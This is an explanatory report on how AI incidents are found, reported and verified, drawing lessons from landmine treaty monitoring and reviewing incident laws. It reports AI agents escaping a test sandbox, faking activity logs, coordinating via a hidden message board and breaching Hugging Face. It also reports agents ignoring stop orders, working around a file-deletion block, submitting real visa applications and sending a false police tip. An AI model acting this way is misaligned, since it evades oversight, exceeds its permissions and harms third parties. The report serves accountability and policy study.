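Some AI misbehaviour rarely makes the news because it is technical and does little damage. A programmer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong files is more likely to post a screenshot than to call a newspaper. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for such posts. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted cases with only one of these elements, covertness or an unintended goal,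 such as an agent that openly ignored an instruction.

The search covered five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and narrowed the material in four steps:

| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting deception or alarm, and carry an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, keeping anything doubtful | 183,420 posts |
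| A stronger model scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and the researchers keep scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Software groups posts about the same event, with a manual check of the 14 that went viral | 698 incidents |

One agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite repeated orders to stop. Another was blocked from deleting certain files and looked for a workaround. The highest-scoring case, with 8 out of 9, was the agent that attacked the volunteer in a blog post.

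The evidence is weaker than it looks from the total. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which meant that the evidence was only partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Raising the threshold to 6 would have left only 182. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, and the model they chose agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human experts agreed with each other. But they had picked it as the best of nine models on those same 52 posts, so its measured agreement is probably a little too high.

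Monitors can search posts on X for minor disobedience and deception by AI agents, especially coding agents, and could in principle find a case within minutes of its being posted. They will miss cases involving people who do not use X, companies that forbid staff to share their work, and users who never realise that the AI misled them. X users who post about AI also tend to be technology professionals, so failures in a school or a benefits office are less likely to turn up. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a screenshot may be fake, and that an agent that deletes the wrong folder may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

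### Court rulings on invented citations

Lawyers who use chatbots for research sometimes file documents that cite nonexistent cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such filings. The subject is narrow, but courts are an unusually good source for it because a judge or an opposing lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, and the ruling then records what they found.

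Such a database includes only cases that somebody caught and a judge chose to write about. It misses invented citations that nobody checked or that a lawyer quietly withdrew, as well as rulings that courts do not publish. Cases appear only after the judge has ruled, which may be weeks or months after the filing. The number of rulings could also rise because judges have become more suspicious, even if lawyers have not become more careless.

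News-based trackers pick up some of the same cases. The AIID's batch for February to April 2026 includes a US Justice Department lawyer whose brief contained apparently invented quotations, and lawyers whom a federal appeals court sanctioned over alleged fake citations. But journalists may not report on a small-town lawyer who cites an invented precedent, even when a court ruling records it. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would help it find such cases. Outside the courts, few AI harms come before an official who writes a public account of them.

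### Do these databases just measure journalism?

There is good evidence for the objection that a database built from news articles tells us about journalists rather than AI. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) sorted the AIID's reports by subject and followed them over time. Reports of robot accidents were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, though the accidents presumably continued. Meanwhile, reports on issues such as predictive policing grew. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, chatbots and other generative AI took over much of the coverage. The number of reports also dipped in 2022, which the paper attributes to the way the database collected its data, not to a real fall in incidents.

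The OECD more or less concedes this point. It describes the tool on its site as an "automated media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts 14 themes by whether their share of coverage is rising, intermittent or falling. Coverage is worth measuring, as long as nobody cites the results as trends in harm.

Editors can partly correct the bias by searching where coverage is thin. Atherton's Balkan searches found gaps going back to 2023. But these searches still relied on journalists and fact-checkers, so they reduced the bias towards English but did little about the bias towards good stories. They also introduced a new distortion, because the Balkans now have better coverage than regions that no editor has searched as closely. If an archive published which languages and sources its editors searched, and when, readers could more easily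 tell a country with few incidents from one where nobody looked.

The other reply is to add channels that do not depend on news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AIID. Part of the gap exists because the AIID requires a harm or near harm, and some of the screenshots show neither. But several of the most serious cases appear in both collections, including the attack on the volunteer, a coding tool that wiped a user's drive, and an AI agent implicated in a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. News coverage seems to catch agents' dramatic failures fairly well but miss most of the small ones.

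The X study also compared the rise in incidents with the rise in related posts, as a partial check on whether greater attention explained it. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. So more talk about AI does not explain the whole rise. But several new agents came out during those months, and the rise may come from more people using them, or from users posting better evidence, even if no model became more likely to misbehave.

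The sceptic is therefore largely right about trends and rankings, but the objection has much less force against individual cases. If a facial recognition error put an innocent woman in jail, that remains true even if a reporter covered the story because it was shocking. Combining several biased channels does not remove the bias. Researchers can use the overlap between channels as a starting point for estimating how many cases were missed, but a harm that leaves no public trace will be absent from all of them. An applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. Some incidents remain unknown to the public until the company involved finds and reports them. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI disclosed two "critical" incidents only months later.

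The Monitor also learns of much mine use from the press, so it hasn't fully escaped this problem. But its researchers can also question people who have published nothing, and can ask them the same questions every year. No AI tracker described here does that routinely. A tracker could start by asking hospital safety officers, legal aid lawyers and trade unions in a few countries. Their answers would have their own biases, but wouldn't depend on whether a newspaper chose to cover the harm.

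## Obtaining information that governments and companies hold

Interviews and news searches rarely reveal how many mines an army keeps in a guarded depot, or what an AI company's logs recorded during a test that went wrong. Only the government or the company has those facts, so outsiders have to persuade or compel it to release them. The Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to declare a good deal of information every year. AI companies have much narrower disclosure duties, and most of what outsiders know about their recent failures comes from accounts the companies volunteered.

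### Declarations that anyone could test

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each state party to report within six months of the treaty taking effect for it, and to update the report by 30 April each year after that. The UN publishes the reports. Each report commits the government to a specific number of mines, which anyone who has a photograph, a leaked document or an officer's account can check. The Monitor's staff used these figures as a baseline for their own research, and caught Ecuador's mistake about its retained mines by using a declared figure.

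The ICBL wanted a report even from countries that had almost certainly never owned a mine. Until a government files a report, nobody can tell whether it has no mines or has not looked. A government that has declared zero is also in a much more awkward position if mines turn up in one of its depots.

No inspector checks the reports, so a government can lie in them. But a false report is riskier than saying nothing, because it leaves a precise, dated statement that later evidence can contradict.

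### How first reports rose from 63% to 96%

In 2001 only 63% of states parties had submitted their first report. By October 2005 the figure was 96%, according to Mary Wareham's chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin. The ICBL sent governments regular reminders, and Landmine Monitor published fact sheets naming the countries whose reports were due soon or already late. Its researchers also went from ministry to ministry in each country to ask for the report. This sometimes helped the officials who had to write it, because their defence ministries had been reluctant to give them stockpile figures.

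Campaigners also helped governments write their reports by explaining what each form required, commenting on drafts, and working with the verification centre VERTIC on a guide. The Monitor began publishing country profiles before many governments had filed anything, and these profiles showed officials how much detail to give. Early government reports on national laws often cited the act of ratification or a law on mine clearance but left out any penalties for breaking the ban.

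Officials often borrowed wording from the Monitor's profiles for their own reports. This probably made the reports fuller, but a report that repeats the Monitor's text doesn't independently confirm it. If a profile wrongly stated that a country had no stockpile and an official copied the sentence, the mistake would gain the government's authority, and the two sources would seem to confirm each other.

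As an insider, Wareham had some reason to credit the Monitor's work, but her chapter also mentions other causes. The states parties were legally required to file reports by a set date. In 2000 Belgium began leading a group of governments that worked on reporting. The states parties also set up committees that met between the annual meetings, a fund that helped officials from poorer countries attend, and a small support unit.

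The share of states that have filed a first report also tends to rise over time, because each late report adds permanently to the total. It would probably have grown somewhat even if campaigners had done nothing. The 96% figure also doesn't show how many governments kept up their yearly updates. Still, the campaign's researchers did much of the work of pressing ministries for reports, one country at a time, and this very likely made some difference.

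### Watching governments destroy their mines

A report that an army has destroyed its stockpile is hard to check afterwards, because no weapons are left to count. The ICBL therefore pressed governments to let people watch the destruction. Campaigners, mine survivors and journalists came to attend routinely, although they sometimes had to ask for an invitation. By 2006, governments had turned away only a handful of them. Wareham writes that governments came to appreciate the good publicity.

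Witnesses can confirm that a particular batch of mines blew up, but they cannot know whether another remains in a depot they were not shown. The government also chooses the date and place, and this kind of access works best when it has good news to show.

In 2001 the Monitor reported that Ugandan forces had used mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, particularly in the battle for Kisangani in June 2000. Uganda denied it, but that September it agreed to the ICBL's suggestion of a full investigation. In February 2002 it told other states parties that a joint commission with Rwanda would look into the allegations, and then it said nothing more. When the ICBL complained publicly in September 2003, Uganda replied that the investigation was complete and that it would not publish the report. Other states parties could have used the treaty's formal procedure to demand an explanation, but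 none did.

### The evidence inside AI companies

Like Uganda, AI companies often investigate themselves and decide how much to publish. A user whose AI agent deletes the wrong files may have a screenshot, but the company is likely to have the log of each step the agent took, the exact version of the model, and internal messages that show when staff noticed the problem. If something goes wrong during testing, before the product has users, outsiders may not even have a screenshot.

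*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes formal systems through which companies, users and victims report what they know to institutions that oversee AI products. Those institutions can use the reports to prevent similar incidents, spot new risks and check whether safety measures work. Several governments now have reporting rules, but the rules cover different events, and the information goes mostly to officials.

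California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

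The public will see very little of what developers report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES tells developers on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* to submit them confidentially. Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review reports from developers.

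New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to have safety protocols, tests, regular audits and a process for reporting incidents. It also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives more detailed guidance. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation. Developers also don't routinely have to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

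**The White House.** In October 2026 a new federal task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses. Companies that follow the guidance would preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and share information with the three agencies.

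Of these, the federal guidance defines an incident most broadly, but it is voluntary for companies. California's duty is binding and has a firm deadline, but it covers very few events.

### How the Hugging Face breach became known

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. During the test, a large group of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and data. The agents were apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test.

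OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the company's own chronology. Set beside the public announcements, it shows how long the warning signs stayed inside the company:

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide that the test can continue | Nothing |
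| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken over an internal software service, and take it offline | Nothing |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected it | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19–20 July | Staff notice suspicious activity and connect it to Hugging Face | Nothing new |
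| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI names its own models as the attackers |

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes the exchange on 16 July, when OpenAI asked the victim, Hugging Face, whether OpenAI should worry about an attack that its own agents had carried out. Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

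Hugging Face was unusually well placed to expose the breach because it detected and stopped the attack and was willing to talk about it. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack, or might have kept quiet to protect its reputation. OpenAI might still have traced the attack, since its staff found suspicious activity on their own systems on 19 July, but outsiders would have learned of it only if OpenAI told them.

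Hugging Face, the victim, also gave the fuller account at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' accounts on 29 July. OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its full technical report on 26 August. In the report, it conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

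### Why California did not require a report

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack reproduces. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from the developer losing control of a model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk". Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) summarises the threshold for that as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and evidently caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

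The other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This seems to be the closest fit, because some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception must also indicate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That interpretation could be challenged because the test was designed to measure hacking, but the state has not challenged it.

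All of this was deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists late changes to the bill, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and another that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener now says that an earlier, tougher bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener is not a neutral source, because he wrote both bills and is running for Congress partly on the issue. But the vetoed bill would have required yearly audits by outsiders, which SB 53 does not.

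The Office of Emergency Services replies that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving AI reportable. That is partly reasonable, since an office that received a report of every minor intrusion might overlook the serious ones. But an AI accident that killed 50 people would be in the news within hours. Mandatory reports are most useful for events that nobody else would notice, and California's threshold leaves most of those out. The office's first summary to the legislature, in January 2027, could accurately list no incidents for the year it covers, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company during that year.

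OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, still recommended that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later laws. If so, the summer of 2026 was an early test of the law, and the evidence reached the public by routes other than the law.

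### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune (2026).

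This was far more access than the public usually gets, and OpenAI extended it twice when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI also set the limits. It defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers list other subjects that they agreed to leave alone:

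- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether the agents had attacked anyone else through the same message board
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly and planned adequate repairs

The researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask staff for data. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to review the transcripts, and they describe that model as often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except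 where the report notes it.

As a result, no independent party has established what OpenAI's managers knew between May and July, or whether they should have stopped the tests. OpenAI's chronology gives part of the answer, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it provides almost no evidence about how the company was run.

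State prosecutors can demand more information by subpoena. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Alabama's had announced one in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A subpoena might uncover the internal messages that METR never asked for, but prosecutors collect evidence for a possible case and may never publish it.

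### Disclosures that companies choose to make

After the Hugging Face breach, other companies began to disclose similar events. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported their models getting out of test environments, and warned that other companies' silence did not prove they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed a case within about two months. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

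Anthropic published several more cases in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

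The Philadelphia case shows a weakness in the usual reporting deadline, which starts when the developer discovers an incident. Such a deadline does nothing to make companies look harder for incidents, and may even favour those that look less. By California's standard of 15 days from discovery, Anthropic was fairly quick, but the police had waited more than two months and did not think it was quick. OpenAI likewise went public a day after connecting its agents to Hugging Face, but nearly two months after a team had first seen them misbehave.

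Hardly anyone would have heard about the visa applications without voluntary disclosure. But such disclosure reveals very little about how often these incidents happen, or at which company. By publishing several cases, Anthropic may look more accident-prone than a competitor that monitors its models less closely. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more there are.

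Companies also exchange some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an agreement under which they share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement works or how much the members use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors", which need not include the public.

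### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

When a company keeps an incident to itself, employees may be the only people who can reveal it. SB 53 protects some of them. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety team would presumably qualify, but a colleague who trains models and happens to see something alarming might not.

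Contractors do not qualify for the whistleblower protections because legislators removed them from the bill late in the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that such amendments made the law's safeguards much weaker than its supporters advertise. The narrow definition probably matters most in cases like the OpenAI breach, where the early signs appeared in ordinary training runs and security alerts.

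An investigation can discourage employees from raising safety concerns, as Alabama's subpoena of OpenAI shows. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena demands the names of all staff who have ever voiced safety worries about a model test. The state has reason to ask, since those employees could testify about whether the company ignored warnings. But an engineer who expects to end up on a prosecutor's list may well say nothing, or at least put nothing in writing.

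SB 53's whistleblower rules don't help outside researchers, because they are not company employees. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted computing credits that it values at about $400,000, and it depends on companies' goodwill for access. METR acknowledges in its report that its researchers worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The researchers stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but researchers with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh that risk.

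The Monitor's researchers also depended on officials for some information, but they were less vulnerable to losing access. Every state party had to submit an Article 7 report, whatever it thought of the researchers, and a ministry that stopped talking to them could not withdraw the reports it had already filed.

### Proposals for independent investigation

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which respond directly to what went wrong in the Hugging Face case. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered the breach. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, specify which data companies must preserve, and require developers to plan repairs that someone then follows up. Finally, it calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. These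 could have helped Hugging Face, which cut the agents off on 13 July but didn't learn whose they were until 20 July.

The remaining recommendation is to try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give a company some protection if it reported early and honestly. Companies may not report candidly without it. Protecting the act of reporting would do the public little harm, but if the protection also covered the underlying negligence, a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it.

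Matias and Zhang, whose memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, are more worried about the systems that such laws leave out. The act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that autonomy and context of use are better measures of risk, because a small model can also do harm if someone gives it enough freedom and the right tools. They would extend reporting to businesses that deploy models whose weights anyone can download, because the developers of those models usually cannot see how people use them. They also want common standards for reports and strict rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

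This would cover many more of the harms that the AI trackers record, most of which do not involve a frontier laboratory. It would also be much harder to run, because a government can keep in touch with a dozen large developers more easily than with every clinic and call centre that has installed an agent. GovAI's proposals are probably the better place to start because the parties are few and known, as they are under the Mine Ban Treaty.

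There is less agreement about who should investigate. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with broad access that lets them run the models involved and analyse their training data. CSET, the Georgetown research centre whose harm categories the MIT tracker uses, earlier proposed a permanent investigation agency, alongside mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. An agency with legal powers could investigate without being invited and examine management as well as models. But it would also need staff who can interpret a thousand very long transcripts, and few governments employ many people with that skill. One workable arrangement might be to give the agency the power to demand evidence and let it bring in researchers like METR's to analyse it.

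### Confidential reports or public ones

The first argument for confidentiality is security. A full account of how agents broke into a company can show the next attacker how to do it, at least until someone fixes the flaws. Companies also fear lawsuits. Hoefer notes that a frank report may record what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. A company that expects its report to become evidence will have lawyers write it and will probably leave out the near misses.

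But when reporting is confidential, outsiders can't check the companies or the officials. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a senior legislator can't tell, an independent monitor probably can't either. Other potential victims also get no warning, and people with contrary evidence don't know to come forward, whereas Ecuador corrected its number because people outside its government had read it.

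The two sides mostly disagree about different kinds of information, so a regime could set separate rules for each kind. A company could publish the basic facts within days: that an incident happened, when it began, which model was involved, who was affected and whether anyone independent is investigating. It could give the technical details to officials, who would keep them confidential until the flaws were fixed, and its engineers' candid analysis could stay confidential for longer. The basic facts would be enough for the AI Incident Database to open a record and would be of almost no use to an attacker.

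Some companies would still be tempted to report nothing. AI laws could follow the Mine Ban Treaty and require every large developer to file a public statement each year, even if it had no incidents to declare. A former employee, a victim or a rival's security team could then show that a company's declaration of no incidents was wrong.

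## Checking a claim before publishing it

Government declarations and screenshots from strangers can both be wrong. By the early 2000s, the Landmine Monitor had a routine for catching errors before publication, which included writing to governments it was about to accuse. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) aim only to check that a source supports what they write, not whether the source is right.

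### Writing to the accused government

The Monitor's researchers compared different people's accounts of the same events, and checked each government's declarations against whatever other evidence they had. They found gaps and discrepancies, for example in the numbers of mines that states reported destroying, and tried to get an explanation before the report went to print.

According to Mary Wareham's chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin, Landmine Monitor checked serious accusations by letter. It wrote to every government that it might name as a user of mines and worked the answer into that country's entry. If an answer arrived too late for print, the Monitor posted it in full on its website under the heading "Comments Received".

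This right of reply (the accused party's chance to answer before or alongside publication) protects the monitor as well as the government. An official may be able to show that a photograph comes from another country, or that the army unit had already left the area. If the government denies everything, readers can see what it left unanswered. But a guilty government also gets time to prepare its story. That matters little when the researchers already hold their evidence, but more when the accused party could still delete evidence.

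The Monitor also matched its wording to the evidence. Wareham writes that between 1999 and 2005 it found no "definitive" evidence that any state party had used antipersonnel mines. It had "serious" evidence against Uganda and "compelling" evidence against several countries that had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, including Angola, where officials admitted the use. These adjectives are better than nothing, but they don't show how much stronger "compelling" is than "serious", or what would have made the evidence "definitive".

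Governments supplied some corrections after the Monitor had begun publishing. Nobody had thought of Australia as a producer of antipersonnel mines before 2000, when it told the Monitor that it had made them until the early 1980s.

### Ecuador's 170,344 retained mines

Ecuador declared that it would keep 170,344 antipersonnel mines for training. The figure was clearly implausible, since the informal limit was hundreds or thousands. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) raised it at a meeting of treaty members in May 2000, and other governments then asked Ecuador to explain. A member of Ecuador's delegation told the campaigners that the number was an error.

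Ecuador's next report, in August 2000, gave 170,344 as the size of its whole stockpile, so somebody had apparently reported the total as the number of mines to be kept. The army had transferred 154,344 of the mines for destruction between March and July, and Ecuador planned to keep the other 16,000. It later reduced that number to 3,970.

Ecuador corrected a mistake when it changed the figure from 170,344 to 16,000, but the further cut to 3,970 was a change of policy. The campaigners needed only a rough idea of how many mines a training programme uses, not secret information, to query the original figure. But querying a report cannot show that the replacement figures are right, and the Monitor still depended largely on Ecuador's word for those.

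### Nigeria's missing stockpile

Nigeria's case was harder because its army had said it had no antipersonnel mines left, so there was no suspicious number to query. The photographs from the Lagos depot fire of January 2002 suggested it still had some, as did press reports that such a mine had injured someone the day after the fire.

The photographs and press reports together were good evidence that the depot had held antipersonnel mines. They could not show how many there were, or whether the army had lied or lost track of them. Nigeria finally admitted to having mines in 2004, about two years after the photographs, when it declared them and said it would keep all of them for training.

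Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a declared site holds what a government says it holds, but have far more difficulty confirming that the government has left nothing out, explains Ola Dahlman in Vignard, Dahlman and colleagues' *Arms control verification* (2010). Dahlman spent more than twenty years on verification of the nuclear test ban. Even nuclear inspectors with legal rights of access had this trouble with Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Monitor had no such rights, and without the fire it might never have learned of Nigeria's mines. Outsiders are in a similar position when an AI company declares no incidents.

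### Tracing weapons and grading airstrikes

Other weapons monitors use more formal methods. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation founded in 2011, sends investigators to places where soldiers or police have captured weapons. The investigators photograph each item and record its serial number and other markings. The organisation then asks the manufacturer or the exporting government who bought the item, asks that buyer who received it next, and continues until someone has no record or refuses to answer.

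*Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) documents more than 40,000 items recovered in Iraq and Syria. It traces one anti-tank weapon from a factory in the European Union to the United States, which supplied it to a party in the Syrian war. Islamic State fighters in Iraq had the weapon within about two months of it leaving the factory.

A serial number is strong evidence because it stays on the weapon and somebody else holds a matching record. But a trace normally identifies the last documented owner, who may have sold the weapon, lost it in battle or had it stolen. Investigators need further evidence, such as a witness or a transfer document, to establish which of these happened.

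Airwars, a London non-profit founded in 2014, assesses claims that airstrikes and other explosive weapons have killed or injured civilians. Its researchers collect local reports, including social media posts in local languages, and grade each alleged event:

| Airwars grade | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report it, and nobody plausibly contradicts them |
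| Weak | Only one source reports it |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces for the same harm |
| Discounted | Later evidence shows that the dead were fighters, or that somebody else was responsible |

The grades let Airwars publish a weakly supported claim without presenting it as established. They also show readers what kind of evidence would change its assessment. The weak point is the top grade, which depends on an admission by the accused military, so a well-documented strike can stay at "fair" for years because the military won't admit to it.

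In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians, while Airwars put the likely number at more than 8,000. The coalition mainly checked allegations against its own strike records and video, and often rejected those it couldn't match to a strike. Airwars had local reports but not the military's records.

Site visits support the higher range. In *The Uncounted* (2017), a *New York Times Magazine* investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported visiting almost 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and finding that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157. These sites were not a sample of the whole war, so the one-in-five rate can't be applied everywhere. But a difference that large is hard to explain by sampling, and it suggests that an accused party's internal review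 is poor evidence that nothing happened.

### What an AIID editor checks

The AIID's current guide, which Atherton and McGregor issued in October 2026, accepts a single source for a record if that source clearly supports the event, the AI system's role and the harm. The best source is a public document that directly establishes what happened, such as a court filing, a recall notice or a company's own disclosure. Independent news reports with clear sourcing rank next, followed by specialist or local reports with facts that nobody else has. A first-hand social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. Editors should avoid screenshots and reposts that nobody can trace to their origin.

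Editors also have to check that the source reports that AI was involved. A reporter may have written only that a video was "digitally altered", or may have relied on detection software, which under the guide is not enough by itself to call a video AI-generated. Editors must not guess the developer either. If a law firm files invented citations and nobody says which tool produced them, an editor can't enter OpenAI as the developer just because many lawyers use ChatGPT.

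The wording of a title depends on what has been established and by whom. If a company admits that an event happened but disputes the harm, the editor states the event as fact and hedges the claim of harm. If a case is settled without an admission, the editor still calls the wrongdoing "alleged". If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the editor attributes that judgment to whoever made it.

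These rules sensibly stop the archive from presenting a lawsuit's allegations as proven. But "reportedly" can cover both a six-month newspaper investigation and a single post by an unhappy customer. Readers have to open the sources to tell which, and anyone who downloads the whole database to count incidents is unlikely to do that. A grade like Airwars' would include that information in the record itself.

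The guide's final checklist does not include asking the company for comment. This omission is understandable for published articles, which the archive's editors mostly work from, because a newspaper has usually asked already. It is harder to defend for social media posts, where nobody may have asked. Even a short letter to the developer, with the reply attached to the record, would bring the AIID closer to the Monitor's practice. Because one editor does most of the work, the AIID would probably have to start with the most serious allegations.

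Under the AIID's correction rules, editors should pause or revise a record if later reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged. If nobody can still support the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors openly and to add a note when they change what a record covers.

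### Deciding what the claim is

Before checking a claim, an editor has to decide which event it concerns. Under the AIID's rules, editors add lawsuits, official inquiries and further articles about an incident to its existing record. A coordinated disinformation campaign can have its own record, and a fake video within the campaign can have a separate one if it had a distinct victim or consequence. The same article may then support both records, so a researcher who treats them as independent cases will overstate the evidence.

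Software can help with part of this. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match reports to existing incidents in the AIID by text similarity. They used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The right incident was among the model's top three suggestions in 98.2% of tests, compared with 77.2% when it had only titles. But every test report had a matching incident, so the tests did not measure how well the model could tell whether an event is new, which editors often have to decide.

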